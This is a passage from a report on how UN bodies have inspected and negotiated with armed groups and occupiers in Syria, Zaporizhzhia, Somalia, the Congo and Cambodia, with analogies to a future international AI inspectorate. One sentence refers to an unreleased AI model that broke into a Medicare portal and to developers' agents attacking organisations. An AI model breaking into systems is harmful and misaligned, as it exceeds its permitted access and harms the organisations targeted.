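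The government agreed to cease fire for a few hours a day, but its agreement did not bind the opposition forces across the front line. The inspectors therefore looked for an opposition commander with standing in the area and asked him to take "custody" of them. His side protected the convoy, led the team to witnesses and held back the crowds. Snipers fired on the inspectors during the first visit and disabled a car, but the team replaced it and continued. They interviewed survivors, took blood and soil samples and examined rocket fragments. Within four weeks of the attack, they reported clear and convincing evidence of sarin. Their mandate did not allow them to say who had fired the rockets.

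In September 2013 Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its declared stockpile. The Security Council then decided, in Resolution 2118, that "all parties in Syria" must cooperate with the OPCW's inspectors. This wording probably bound the rebels as well, under the test that the International Court of Justice set out in its Kosovo opinion. But the resolution did not secure safe passage into rebel territory, and the inspectors had to negotiate each trip.

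In April 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission to look into reports that helicopters were dropping barrels of chlorine on villages. On 27 May a joint OPCW and UN convoy set out for one of them, Kafr Zita. The OPCW had negotiated a ceasefire for the day with both the government and armed groups in the area (OPCW 2014). The truce was to last from 8 am to 6 pm, according to a Syrian government statement in Lincoln Daily News. Shortly after the convoy left government territory, a bomb wrecked the lead vehicle. The team moved to the other vehicles and turned back. The Washington Examiner's *OPCW-UN fact-finding mission was ambushed* reports that in a built-up area gunmen fired automatic weapons at the vehicle now in front and briefly detained the people in the remaining two. Syria's main opposition group intervened to get them released. One driver had minor injuries.

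The government blamed terrorists, its usual word for the rebels, and an opposition media centre blamed the government. The inspectors could not tell whether whoever planted the bomb had broken the ceasefire or had never been party to it. The government had agreed to provide security only in the areas it controlled. The opposition group that freed the captives evidently had influence over the gunmen, but not enough to prevent the attack.

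The mission carried on without reaching the village. Its members spoke to doctors from Kafr Zita about the patients they had treated and watched video of the attack and of the munitions, according to Middle East Eye. They later interviewed witnesses outside Syria. In December 2014 the OPCW reported that the mission had completed its work on three villages. The mission concluded with a high degree of confidence that someone had used chlorine as a weapon in them. Again it had no mandate to determine who was responsible. Member states did not give the OPCW a team for that purpose until 2018. The team's latest report, which the OPCW (2026) issued in January, concerns another attack on Kafr Zita more than nine years earlier, in October 2016.

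If a developer shut out an AI inspectorate, the inspectors could work in a similar way, by interviewing former employees, studying the logs of organisations that the developer's agents had attacked and testing any models it sells. They would learn much less about an unreleased model, like the one that broke into the Medicare portal.

### Inspectors at an occupied power station

Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. On 1 September Rafael Grossi, the director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, led a team across the front line to the plant, and the agency has had staff there ever since. The difficulty is different from that in Sudan or Syria because Russia is a state and a member of the agency. The agency must work with Russia, which controls the plant in practice, although the plant legally belongs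 to Ukraine, another member.

It does so by keeping legal questions separate from daily arrangements. At the plant it continues to apply its safeguards agreement with Ukraine. The UN General Assembly declared Russia's annexation of the region invalid in October 2022, and the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025) states that the agency complies with that resolution. The report also has to describe things that Russia does as if it owned the plant, such as an inspection by its nuclear regulator before licensing two of the reactors. Each time, a footnote refers back to the paragraph on the resolution to show that, as in the last sentence of Article 3, legal status is unaffected.

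Grossi goes to the Russians on practical matters. In June 2025, three days after seeing President Zelensky in Kyiv, he met the head of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, in Kaliningrad to discuss the plant and the safe rotation of his teams. Both sides care which route the teams take. The teams at first crossed the front from Ukrainian-held territory. In December 2024 a drone hit one of the agency's vehicles during a rotation and destroyed its rear, but nobody was hurt, according to UN News' *Nuclear energy watchdog chief raises 'serious' safety concerns* (2025). Early the next year a team came in through Russian-held territory for the first time, and Ukraine protested that Russia had forced the change. When the 37th team, of four experts, took over in November 2026, Russian soldiers, national guardsmen and police provided security, according to TASS's *Regular rotation of IAEA inspectors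 takes place at Zaporozhye NPP*.

The inspectors see a great deal, but the Russians decide where they may go. In the summer of 2025 they regularly visited the reactor halls, control rooms and fuel stores and watched tests of the emergency generators. They could not enter one of the two electrical switchyards or the western part of the turbine halls, where they reported a military presence. The plant had kept them out of its central warehouse since July 2024. Security personnel sometimes stopped employees from talking openly. When the team asked about plans to connect the plant to the Russian grid, managers replied that the matter was confidential or that they did not know. The IAEA's *Update 311* records that the inspectors were also refused access to a new dam that holds back cooling water.

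In Canada, the agency could take such a complaint to the government and its regulator. Ukraine's regulator licensed Zaporizhzhia but has no power over the people who now run the plant. The agency can only report the refusals to its Board of Governors, which has repeatedly told Russia to leave, without effect.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had more success as a go-between at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. The plant's six reactors are shut down, but their fuel still needs cooling, and the pumps need electricity from outside. Fighting keeps cutting the power lines, and repair crews cannot work under fire, so the agency asks both armies for a local ceasefire around the damaged line. On 25 November 2026 the plant lost its only remaining line and had to rely on diesel generators, with fuel for a little more than ten days. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire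 for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that the agency was trying to arrange its ninth such truce.

That was the plant's 28th complete loss of outside power since the war began. The ninth was in July 2025 and the 15th, according to the IAEA's *Update 348*, was in April 2026. The inspectors have not made the plant safe, but without them outsiders would have to choose between Russian and Ukrainian accounts of its condition, and each truce would need another mediator whom both armies accept.

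### Whether a signature confers legitimacy

Governments often object that an international body gives an armed group legitimacy by signing an agreement with it, even if the agreement leaves the group's legal status unchanged. When the commander of the Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces signed an action plan at the UN's offices in Geneva in June 2019, Turkey, which regards part of that force as a terrorist organisation, condemned the UN. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* in 2010. An American human rights group wanted to teach the PKK, a Kurdish armed group on the US terrorism list, to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The court held by six votes to three that this could be a crime. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that such help gives a group legitimacy, which makes it easier to recruit members and raise money.

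Southern Sudan seems to support this. The agencies treated the SPLM/A's relief arm as an official counterpart, trained its staff and helped it manage public services, and the movement has governed an independent South Sudan since 2011. Yet the movement had also fought for 22 years, and Khartoum agreed to the referendum that led to independence. The food and money that reached rebel territory probably helped the SPLM/A more than Gerety's signature or Grant's visits did. If so, an international body should worry more about what it delivers under an agreement than about the symbolism of signing one.

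Those who defend such agreements reply that there is no other way to gain access. The Taliban have controlled Afghanistan since 2021, and the June 2026 report on children still classes them as a non-state armed group. UN officials talk to them anyway, and the report credits this contact with the release of 185 boys, who then entered UN reintegration programmes. In Ghouta, a mission that refused to deal with rebels could not have taken samples within days of the attack. In Myanmar, the government kept the UN from signing agreements with the two ethnic groups, and no plan allows anyone to check their camps.

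The wish for legitimacy also helps explain why these agreements sometimes work. *Compliant Rebels* (2015), a comparison of rebel groups around the world by the political scientist Hyeran Jo, found that groups seeking legitimacy from their own population or from foreign governments were more likely to obey the laws of war. A group that does not care what outsiders think has little reason to sign an agreement and even less to comply with it. It is sensible to give a group credit only after it has complied. The child-soldier programme does this in principle, because a party leaves the list only after verification, but the group gets a signing ceremony first, as the Houthis did in 2022.

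AI companies have signed voluntary agreements with governments for several years and, like armed groups, get good publicity when they sign. They do not need recognition as states, and their home states have no reason to fear that they will secede with territory. But a home state could still block an agreement, much as happened in Myanmar. For example, a developer in San Francisco could agree to admit a UN agency's inspectors, and the US government could refuse the inspectors visas.

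## Somalia, 1992 to 1995: a mandate with no government to deal with

Sudan, Nepal and Syria each had a recognised government when the UN dealt with rebels there, even if it controlled only part of the country. Somalia had none after January 1991, when rebels drove President Siad Barre out of Mogadishu and then fought each other over who would replace him. Ali Mahdi Mohamed, a businessman, called himself interim president and held the north of the capital. General Mohamed Farah Aidid, from the same rebel movement, rejected the claim and held the south. The Security Council first took up the crisis in January 1992, at the request of Somalia's mission in New York, whose acting head had no functioning government to report to.

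By then war and drought threatened almost 5 million people with hunger and disease. Between April 1992 and March 1993 the Council approved three operations, each relying on a different substitute for the host state's consent.

### Five hundred soldiers, by permission

In March 1992 UN mediators persuaded Aidid and Ali Mahdi to sign a ceasefire for Mogadishu. On 24 April the UN Security Council passed Resolution 751, which set up the first UN Operation in Somalia (UNOSOM I) with an ordinary peacekeeping mandate and no enforcement powers. According to the United Nations, UNOSOM I was to monitor the ceasefire, protect staff and supplies at the port and airport, and escort food from there to distribution centres in and around the city.

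The UN sought consent from the two men whose gunmen controlled the capital. Fifty unarmed observers arrived in July. Aidid did not agree to a force of 500 soldiers until 12 August, and the last of them, from a Pakistani battalion, landed on 28 September, according to Deseret News' *Here is a chronology of recent events in Somalia* (1992). Deploying this one battalion had taken five months, during a famine. The two leaders' consent did not restrain anyone else. The Government of Canada's *United Nations Operation in Somalia I* describes continued fighting between clans, and heavily armed bandits stealing relief supplies in the countryside.

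In late August the Council raised the limit on security personnel to 3,500 and extended their task to convoys and feeding centres throughout Somalia. Mohamed Sahnoun, the Algerian diplomat who had spent months winning over Aidid and the clan elders, complained in *Somalia: The Missed Opportunities* (1994) that UN headquarters had announced the increase without consulting him or the Somali leaders. He resigned in October. By November Aidid wanted the peacekeepers out. According to United Nations figures, UNOSOM I never had more than 54 observers and 893 troops and support staff.

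### Force in place of consent

Late that month Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali proposed using Chapter VII, under which the Council can act without anyone's consent. According to his account of the Council's discussion, printed in the German journal Blätter, members doubted that the existing methods could bring the situation under control. The United States offered to lead a force, and the Council accepted on 3 December.

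Somalia's famine and civil war were inside one country, but the UN Security Council determined in Resolution 794 (1992) that "the magnitude of the human tragedy" was itself a threat to international peace. The Council also stressed the "unique character" of the situation, which reassured governments that feared a precedent. It then authorised "all necessary means" to secure the delivery of aid. According to *Operation Restore Hope* (1993), this was the first time the UN had approved force for that purpose.

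Murphy (2002), in *The Political and Diplomatic Background to the Establishment of UNIFIL in Lebanon*, which also covers Somalia, explains why the Council had little choice. The fighting had left no party or clan that the UN could conveniently treat as the government, and the factions had no agreement among themselves that a force could be based on. Chapter VII made the deployment legal without a government or an agreement, but the UN still did not know whom to negotiate with, which Murphy counts among the UN's more serious dilemmas.

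The American-led Unified Task Force, UNITAF, had around 37,000 troops from 24 countries, about forty times as many as UNOSOM I, and covered some 40 per cent of the country. Its commanders answered to Washington rather than to the UN. UNITAF did not legally need the factions' permission, but the American envoy, Robert Oakley, sought their cooperation and got Aidid and Ali Mahdi to sign a truce in Mogadishu two days after the first marines landed. UNITAF had only to make the country safe enough for relief. Boutros-Ghali also wanted it to disarm the factions, but the Americans refused to do so systematically and let the factions keep heavy weapons at declared storage sites. The factions mostly left UNITAF alone, and by the end of the year food was moving again.

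### What the factions signed in Addis Ababa

Meanwhile, the UN tried to get the factions to form a government it could deal with. Their leaders met in Addis Ababa in January 1993 and agreed on a ceasefire on the 8th. A week later they signed the *Agreement on implementing the cease-fire and on modalities of disarmament* (1993), under which they would hand over all their heavy weapons to UNITAF and UN troops by the end of March. The troops would hold the weapons until a legitimate Somali government could take them. Militias across the country would move into camps outside the main towns and disarm at the same time, while foreign donors paid for their upkeep.

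Fifteen men signed for what the UN counted as 14 movements. Three had two rival branches, each with its own signatory. Four of the fifteen men signed for members of the Somali National Alliance (SNA), Aidid's coalition. Ali Mahdi's own name does not appear among the signatories. The Somali National Movement, which had declared the north-west independent as Somaliland in 1991, did not sign. CSVR, a South African research centre, lists it as a party only to a later declaration, in 1994.

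*The General Agreement signed in Addis Ababa on 8 January 1993* (1993) obliged every signatory to secure the support of his followers, which was hard to do. The Los Angeles Times' *14 Somali Factions Sign Cease-Fire Agreement* reported that Somalia's telephones barely worked and that it was unclear how soon the leaders could tell their forces about the ceasefire. Many gunmen belonged to no militia or took orders only loosely.

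At a larger conference in March, fifteen leaders signed the *Addis Ababa Agreement* (1993). They repeated their promise to disarm and asked the UN to help them complete most of the disarmament within 90 days. The leaders, Aidid among them, also urged the UN forces to apply "strong and effective sanctions" to anyone who broke the ceasefire agreement. A Transitional National Council of 74 members was to be "the repository of Somali sovereignty" for the next two years. The council might have given the UN a state counterpart, but it never met.

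Aidid had disputed the terms from the start. In January he held up the final statement over who would be invited to the March conference, and he wanted special status there because he had helped to topple Siad Barre. The agreement gave each of the 15 movements one seat on the council, however many fighters it had, and gave the other 59 seats to the regions and the capital. A commander with one of the country's strongest militias would have surrendered his weapons for the same single seat as the smallest signatory. Faction leaders who stayed on in Addis Ababa signed another paper on 30 March that gave them more control over the seats, but the UN kept treating the 27 March text as the valid one. By December the SNA wanted to revise the agreement itself.

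### A mandate to disarm and rebuild

On 26 March, a day before the leaders at the conference signed their agreement, the Council adopted Resolution 814, which created UNOSOM II, again under Chapter VII. UN troops had fought in the Congo in the 1960s, but at the invitation of its government.

Boutros-Ghali's plan, which the Council approved, called for 20,000 troops, 8,000 more for logistics and about 2,800 civilians. According to the United Nations' history of the operation, UNOSOM II would cover the whole country. It would keep the factions' heavy weapons under control, seize small arms from unauthorised fighters and act against any faction that broke or threatened to break the ceasefire. It would also clear mines, help refugees return and help rebuild the police, the courts and local councils. Jonathan Howe, a retired American admiral, headed the mission, and Çevik Bir, a Turkish general,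 commanded its troops. The mission took over from UNITAF on 4 May.

Resolution 814 dealt with the lack of a government in two ways. The Council demanded that the factions keep their January promises to one another, which gave those promises the backing of a Security Council order. It also asked the UN to help Somalis create the institutions that would eventually take over. But the UN needed the faction leaders' cooperation to form those institutions, and it might have to use force to disarm the same leaders.

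### The inspection of 5 June 1993

Aidid already suspected the UN of favouring his rivals. While he was at the March conference, forces hostile to him had smuggled weapons into the southern port of Kismayo, according to Wikipedia's *United Nations Operation in Somalia II*. In May UN officials manoeuvred to replace him as chairman of a peace conference for central Somalia. The conference collapsed, and Aidid's station, Radio Mogadishu, accused the UN of wanting to colonise the country. UN officials discussed how to silence the station.

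Several of the SNA's declared weapons sites were in south Mogadishu, including one at the radio station. On Friday 4 June, the Muslim day of prayer, UNOSOM II notified Abdi Hassan Awale, Aidid's interior minister, that it would inspect them the next morning. Awale told the messenger that this was unacceptable and meant war, but the UN went ahead.

The following day Pakistani soldiers went to the sites. A rumour spread that they had come to seize the radio station, and crowds gathered. Militiamen then attacked Pakistani troops in several parts of south Mogadishu, including twelve who were helping unload food at a feeding station. Howe said the attackers had put women and children in front of armed men. The Independent reported that Italian troops rescued Pakistani and American soldiers trapped in the fighting. The UN's history lists 25 Pakistanis dead, 10 missing and 54 wounded, while a later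 commission of inquiry counted 24 dead.

The UN considered a visit to count the weapons a modest step, because the factions had agreed in January to give them up. The SNA saw an armed force arriving at its radio station on less than a day's notice. No neutral authority could settle the dispute, because the only body above Aidid was the Security Council, which had sent the UN troops.

The Council met on 6 June and passed Resolution 837, which condemned the attacks as apparently "calculated and premeditated" and confirmed that the UN could arrest and detain those responsible for trial and punishment. The resolution did not name Aidid. Eleven Somali parties declared their support for it two days later. On 12 June UN forces attacked Aidid's weapons stores and took over Radio Mogadishu. Civilians died on 13 June, and the UN promised to investigate. On 17 June Howe called on Aidid to surrender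 and ordered his detention. Howe later offered a reward of $25,000. On 12 July American helicopters fired missiles into a meeting of SNA leaders and clan elders at Awale's house. The Red Cross put the number of dead at 54, and the UN put it at about 20.

No Somali court could have tried Aidid. The UN itself investigated the killing of its soldiers, hunted the suspect and held the prisoners. Human Rights Watch complained in its *World Report 1994* (1994) that military priorities had pushed aside humanitarian and political work and that the intervention raised serious questions of accountability. Alex de Waal, a researcher who investigated abuses by several foreign contingents that summer, recalls in a World Peace Foundation essay that he found the situation worse than he and a colleague had forecast.

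### What the commission of inquiry found

The United States proposed an independent inquiry that autumn, apparently to answer critics who said the UN could not be impartial about attacks on its own troops, according to The Independent's *Inquiry urged into UN deaths*. In November the Council authorised a commission and let Boutros-Ghali choose its members. He picked the chief justice of Zambia, Matthew Ngulube, and two generals, one from Ghana and one from Finland. Their report embarrassed the UN so much that Council ambassadors at first had to read it in a secure room.

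The Los Angeles Times' *A Red-Faced United Nations Keeps Lid on Somalia Report* summarises a leaked copy of the commission's report. The commission concluded that Aidid's faction had orchestrated the attacks of 5 June, but it also blamed the UN's political errors for provoking them, including the dispute over who would chair the conference on central Somalia. It described the mission's leaders as politically naive and largely ignorant of Somali culture. UN officials disagreed on whether the inspection had been genuine or a cover for scouting the radio station. The commission considered the mandate to disarm the factions by force "too pretentious in relation to the instruments and to the will to implement it". It recommended that the UN not attempt enforcement inside a civil war again.

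### From the October battle to the withdrawal

On 3 October 1993 US Army Rangers raided a building in south Mogadishu to capture some of Aidid's senior aides. They took 24 prisoners, but militiamen shot down two helicopters and surrounded the troops. Eighteen Americans died and 75 were wounded. Several hundred Somalis probably died too, though nobody made a reliable count. Television stations around the world showed crowds abusing the bodies of American soldiers. President Clinton soon announced that US forces would leave by 31 March 1994.

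By mid-November the UN had lost more than 80 people, according to the record of Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (1993). The UN could not continue the hunt without the Americans, and it suspended arrests pending the inquiry. In December an American military aircraft flew Aidid to peace talks in Addis Ababa. By 17 January the UN had released the last of its SNA prisoners, after a former chief justice of Zimbabwe reviewed their cases.

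Boutros-Ghali had offered the Council three options: keep the power to disarm the factions by force, rely on their cooperation, or hold only the main ports and airports. He preferred the first, which would have cost about $1 billion a year and required an extra brigade. He asked many governments for troops, but none replied positively. On 4 February 1994 the Council therefore chose the second option in Resolution 897. UNOSOM II would help the factions disarm if they wished, protect ports, airports and aid, train police, and use force only in self-defence. The Council set a new ceiling of 22,000 troops.

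The operation therefore depended again on the consent of faction leaders. The UN restored relations with the SNA, and on 24 March Aidid and Ali Mahdi signed a declaration in Nairobi promising a conference in May to elect a president. The conference never took place. When a Security Council mission visited in October, Ali Mahdi introduced it to allied leaders, including a "new chairman" of Aidid's own movement, according to the mission's report to the United Nations (1994). No faction asked the mission for more than a final extension to March 1995. The last UN troops sailed on 2 March, protected by a multinational fleet.

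Somalia had already begun to make governments more cautious about peace operations. In April 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, the Security Council cut its force there to a few hundred, and in May the Clinton administration set stricter conditions for supporting UN operations. Murphy rejects this lesson, arguing that events in Somalia should not discredit ambitious peace operations in general.

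### What the operations achieved against famine

The United Nations estimates that its agencies and their partners saved at least 250,000 lives in Somalia. It reported that by November 1993 they had vaccinated about three quarters of children under five against measles and 32 hospitals were open. Farmers had seed and tools, and civilian shipping at Mogadishu had increased tenfold in the first half of the year.

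The soldiers' contribution to this is harder to judge. The Refugee Policy Group, a research organisation in Washington, estimated in 1994 that outside aid had saved about 100,000 people, most of them before UNITAF landed. Deaths were already falling by then, and the drought also ended. Still, UNITAF opened roads and ports that the factions had blocked for most of 1992. By January 1994, however, malnutrition was rising again in Mogadishu and the Juba valley, where fighting continued.

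### Why the mandate failed

UNOSOM II's shortage of troops seems to be only part of the explanation. The commission concluded that the Council had given the mission tasks far beyond its means. UNITAF had 37,000 troops to protect relief in less than half of the country, whereas UNOSOM II was to have 28,000, including logistics staff, to disarm all of it. Governments would not send more soldiers when Boutros-Ghali asked. However, the worst fighting was in south Mogadishu, and he reported that voluntary disarmament had made some progress until 5 June. More troops might have limited the losses that day, but the commission traced the attacks partly to political mistakes, which a larger force could also have made.

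Critics of the command arrangements can point to what happened in October. The Rangers and the American Quick Reaction Force were outside UN control, yet the commission found that they had a decisive influence on the whole operation. When Bir ordered Italian officers to take a position by force, they negotiated with Aidid's militia for it instead. When Howe went to Washington to discuss the mission, the UN official with him could not attend most of the meetings because he was not American and had no security clearance. Murphy argues that the Clinton administration then blamed the UN for failures of American policy. This helps explain why one raid could end the campaign, but it explains much less about the June inspection, which UNOSOM II planned and Pakistani troops under its own command carried out.

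A third group of critics argues that the UN stopped being impartial. It helped to remove Aidid from a chairmanship, took his radio station and hunted his commanders, and almost all the prisoners it held came from his faction. The UN's defenders answer that his faction had just killed UN soldiers, and that eleven other parties backed the response. They saw him as a spoiler, a party that gains if an agreement fails and acts to make it fail. The seat formula gave him a motive, but it does not prove that he planned to break the agreement when he signed it. Equal disarmament would also have taken more power from him than from his weaker rivals, however fairly the UN behaved. An AI inspectorate would face this difficulty even without soldiers, because a uniform limit on the most capable models would set back the leading developer most.

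Critics disagree most sharply about whom the UN should have dealt with. Some thought it fell into conflict because it tried to go beyond courting the military leaders. Human Rights Watch, in *Somalia Faces the Future*, argued the opposite, that the UN had put too much effort into deals between those leaders, at the expense of Somalis who wanted reconciliation. Local talks did produce results. In August 1993, while the UN was hunting Aidid in the capital, 152 elders from the Juba region signed a peace agreement that committed more than 20 clans. By the end of the operation, the UN had helped to set up 52 of a possible 92 district councils. But the elders could not stop the militias, and within six months fighting broke out again in Kismayo, the main town of the Juba region. The SNA also blocked some councils through intimidation and set up rivals to others.

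The military leaders could keep a bargain for a while when they needed it. In February 1995, with the UN about to leave, Aidid and Ali Mahdi agreed to run Mogadishu's port and airport through joint committees and to guard them with joint militias. The port opened to commercial ships on 9 March, a week after the last UN troops left. In June a conference of Aidid's supporters declared him president of Somalia, shortly after former allies had voted him out as chairman of his movement. Before the end of the year, fighting between the factions closed the port, and it stayed shut until 2006.

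## Creating a counterpart or taking its place: Congo, Cambodia, Kosovo and East Timor

Somalia's Transitional National Council never met, but elsewhere the UN helped create a counterpart or took its place. In the Congo in the early 1960s, it helped one of several rival governments prevail. In Cambodia in 1991, it dealt with a new council that included all four warring parties, and in Kosovo and East Timor from 1999, it governed the territories itself.

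### Rival governments in the Congo

The Congo became independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960. Within two weeks the army had mutinied, Belgian troops had intervened without permission, and Katanga, the mining province in the south, had declared independence under Moïse Tshombe. President Joseph Kasavubu and Prime Minister Patrice Lumumba asked the UN for help. On 14 July the Security Council authorised military assistance in consultation with their government, and the UN force eventually reached nearly 20,000 troops.

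The UN therefore started with a state counterpart, but in September the two men dismissed each other. Andrew Cordier, the senior UN official in the capital, Léopoldville, closed the airports and the radio station to prevent fighting. This hurt Lumumba more, because Kasavubu could still broadcast from Brazzaville, across the river. Colonel Joseph Mobutu, the army chief of staff, then announced that he was suspending both. In November the General Assembly gave the Congo's seat to Kasavubu's delegation, and in January 1961 Lumumba's enemies killed him in Katanga. By then his deputy, Antoine Gizenga, was running a rival government in Stanleyville, in the east.

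The UN did not want to pick the Congo's prime minister itself, so it tried to get the country's elected parliament to do so. In April 1961 the General Assembly urged parliament to meet and asked the UN to give members of parliament safe conduct, according to the United Nations. Parliament met that July at a university outside Léopoldville, guarded by UN troops. It approved a government under Cyrille Adoula, a former trade unionist, with Gizenga as his deputy. In *Congo, Leopoldville*, a speech to the UN, a Congolese representative said that the new ministers came from every region and all the main parties, except for "the great absentee, South Katanga".

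The vote was less neutral than the guarded campus made it look, because the CIA had secretly worked to help Adoula win. But most governments could accept the result, and the UN again had someone who could speak for the state. The Security Council still could not agree on which of Adoula's opponents to act against. In November 1961 the United States wanted to strengthen the central government against all rebels and secessionists. Time reported that the Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, cast two vetoes because he would approve only measures against Tshombe, not Gizenga. The Council then passed a resolution that condemned the Katangese secession and supported Adoula's government.

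### Union Minière and the money for Katanga

Tshombe could hold out largely because Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a Belgian mining company, funded him. The company produced the province's copper and much of the world's cobalt, and Katanga had supplied nearly half of the Congo's tax revenue before independence. After Katanga seceded, the company paid its taxes and royalties to Tshombe instead of the central government in Léopoldville, and he spent much of the money on soldiers and foreign mercenaries. The payments legally belonged to the Congo, but Tshombe's troops could reach the company's mines and staff, and many of its managers also preferred him.

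UN troops fought Katangese forces in September and December 1961 without ending the secession. Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in September on his way to meet Tshombe. His successor, U Thant (1962), proposed in *The Congo Problem, 1962* that Katanga and the central government split all import and export duties and all mining royalties equally until parliament passed a new law. Everyone in the Congo who earned foreign currency would have to pay it to a central Monetary Council, which would make at least half of Katanga's earnings available for the province's essential needs. The Congo would also get a federal constitution, and a joint commission would have 30 days to plan the merger of the armies.

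Under this plan, Union Minière could have kept exporting and Tshombe would have kept a large income, but he would have lost control of the hard currency that made it easy to pay for mercenaries and weapons. If Tshombe refused, Thant intended to ask all UN members to stop trading with Katanga, and in particular to ban its copper and cobalt, which would have directly reduced the company's sales. Thant did not name Union Minière, and the plan put no obligation on it. He relied on the governments of the countries where it was incorporated and where it sold its metal.

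Those governments disagreed about how far to go. The Press's *Katanga Control* (1962) reported that Katanga had ten days to reply and that Britain regarded the terms as a fair basis for a settlement. At a meeting described in the US State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, the British representative worried about anything that might lead to the use of force. Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, replied that someone had to threaten Tshombe with a programme like Thant's, or the rest of the Congo would soon be in chaos.

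Tshombe accepted the plan in September 1962 and then delayed. In December Thant asked Belgium to press Union Minière to stop paying Katanga. Fighting broke out again at the end of the month, before a ban could have had much effect, and UN troops took the main towns within weeks. In January 1963, after threatening to destroy Union Minière's installations, Tshombe gave up the secession, and the company agreed to hand its foreign exchange to the central authorities. Force ended the secession, so the case is weak evidence that economic pressure alone would have worked. But Tshombe probably made it harder for foreign governments to defend him by stalling on terms that Britain had called fair.

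The Congo later gained ownership of its mines but lacked the technicians to run them. Mobutu, who had seized power in 1965, took over Union Minière's operations at the start of 1967. According to Time, only five of its 2,000 engineers and technicians chose to stay under the new state company, and sales stopped. Copper and cobalt provided half of his government's revenue, so within weeks he signed an agreement to get foreign technicians back.

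### Whether the UN was at war with a state

In April 1961 alone, the General Assembly divided $100 million for the Congo operation among member states. Several governments, including the Soviet Union and France, refused to pay their share of the operation's costs. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the costs of the Congo force and of an earlier one in the Middle East were "expenses of the Organization", which the Charter obliges members to bear.

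*Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), an opinion of the International Court of Justice, held by nine votes to five that the costs of the UN operation in the Congo were expenses of the organization. One objection was that Hammarskjöld had chosen which countries would send troops, although the Charter leaves that decision to the Security Council. The Court replied that the Council had repeatedly reviewed and approved his actions, and that it may act through instruments of its own choice.

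The judges also held that the operation was not enforcement action against a state. The Council had sent troops to help the Congolese government at its request, and the troops "were not authorized to take military action against any State". UN soldiers had by then fought two rounds of battles in Katanga, but no government recognised Katanga as a state. The judges did not say which article of the Charter the Council had used, because they could answer the question without naming one.

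By the same reasoning, a UN force that helped a government against a defiant company would not be taking enforcement action against a state. But this reasoning depends on the government's request, so it would not justify sending inspectors into a developer's laboratory in California without an invitation from the US government.

The UN force left the Congo in June 1964, by which time about 250 UN personnel had died there. The UN had kept the country from breaking up, but rebels held much of the east. Adoula, the counterpart the UN had helped into office, fell within days, after less than three years in power. Tshombe returned from exile to become prime minister of the whole country.

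### A council to sign for Cambodia

In the 1980s, two rival governments claimed to represent Cambodia. Vietnam had invaded and driven out the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement responsible for well over a million deaths, in January 1979. The government it installed in Phnom Penh, later led by Hun Sen, ran most of the country. But most states refused to recognise it because it had come to power through an invasion, and an alliance of the Khmer Rouge, the followers of Prince Norodom Sihanouk and a smaller non-communist group held Cambodia's UN seat. If the UN had treated either side as the Cambodian state, the other would have had little reason to sign a peace agreement.

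The five permanent members of the Security Council first agreed on a framework for a settlement in Cambodia. A few weeks later, in September 1990, the Cambodian parties accepted it in full at a meeting in Jakarta, according to *'Big Five' reach final agreement on framework for settlement*. China had armed the Khmer Rouge, and the Soviet Union had supported Vietnam and Phnom Penh, so each side's main sponsor had already agreed to the terms.

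In Jakarta the parties also formed the Supreme National Council, with six seats for Phnom Penh and two for each of the other three. Nineteen states signed the Paris settlement on 23 October 1991. Its text, printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement on a Comprehensive Political Settlement of the Cambodia Conflict* (1991), made the council the sole source of authority in Cambodia until an elected government took office and gave it the country's UN seat. The council members' signatures committed all Cambodian parties and their armed forces. None of the four parties had to recognise another as the government, and foreign states had a single body to deal with.

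The council's twelve members came from four hostile parties and were unlikely to agree on much, so the negotiators wrote a rule for deadlock. If the council reached a consensus, the UN mission had to follow its advice. If it did not, Sihanouk, whom the members had elected president, could decide what to advise. If he was unable to decide for any reason, the decision passed to the Secretary-General's Special Representative, a post that went to the Japanese diplomat Yasushi Akashi. No party therefore had a veto. In every case, Akashi determined whether the advice was consistent with the agreement, and the UN could disregard even unanimous advice that was not.

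The Supreme National Council delegated to the UN "all powers necessary" to carry out the agreement. The UN Transitional Authority in Cambodia (UNTAC) would organise the election and directly control the ministries responsible for foreign affairs, defence, finance, public security and information. It could place staff with unrestricted access to information in any party's offices, and have officials removed. Each party had to give UNTAC a list of its troops and weapons and a map of its positions. UNTAC would then gather the soldiers in camps, check the weapons they handed over against the lists, and demobilise at least 70 per cent of each party's forces before voter registration ended.

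The penalty for a breach was much weaker. If a party violated the agreement, France and Indonesia, which had chaired the Paris conference, would consult on "appropriate steps".

### How the election survived the Khmer Rouge's withdrawal

UNTAC had about 22,000 people at its peak, including some 16,000 troops. On 30 May 1992 Akashi and his force commander, John Sanderson, tried to drive into Khmer Rouge territory near the Thai border. A few young fighters with a bamboo pole across the road turned them back. Two weeks later, when all four armies were due to start moving into the camps, the Khmer Rouge refused. Their leaders claimed that Vietnamese soldiers were still hiding in the country and that UNTAC had left Hun Sen's officials in charge of the ministries.

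UNTAC found no evidence of a hidden Vietnamese army, but the second complaint had some basis. UNTAC had been slow to send administrators, and those who arrived often could not tell which decisions Phnom Penh's officials were making without them. The other three parties had sent more than 50,000 soldiers to the camps but would not disarm completely while the Khmer Rouge kept their weapons, so UNTAC suspended the process and let many of the soldiers go home on leave.

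Some officers wanted to force their way in. Akashi and Sanderson refused, because the governments that had sent troops had agreed to supervise a peace settlement, not to fight a guerrilla war. In November the Security Council called for a cut in fuel supplies to areas under Khmer Rouge control. It also backed the Supreme National Council's ban on log exports, but timber and gems still crossed into Thailand.

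The UN held the election without the Khmer Rouge in May 1993. About 90 per cent of registered voters took part, despite threats and attacks in the preceding months. Sihanouk's party, now led by his son Norodom Ranariddh, won the most seats and Hun Sen's came second. Hun Sen's party disputed the result, and some of its leaders briefly declared several eastern provinces autonomous. The party still controlled the police and most of the army and administration. The two parties agreed to share power, with Ranariddh as first prime minister and Hun Sen as second.

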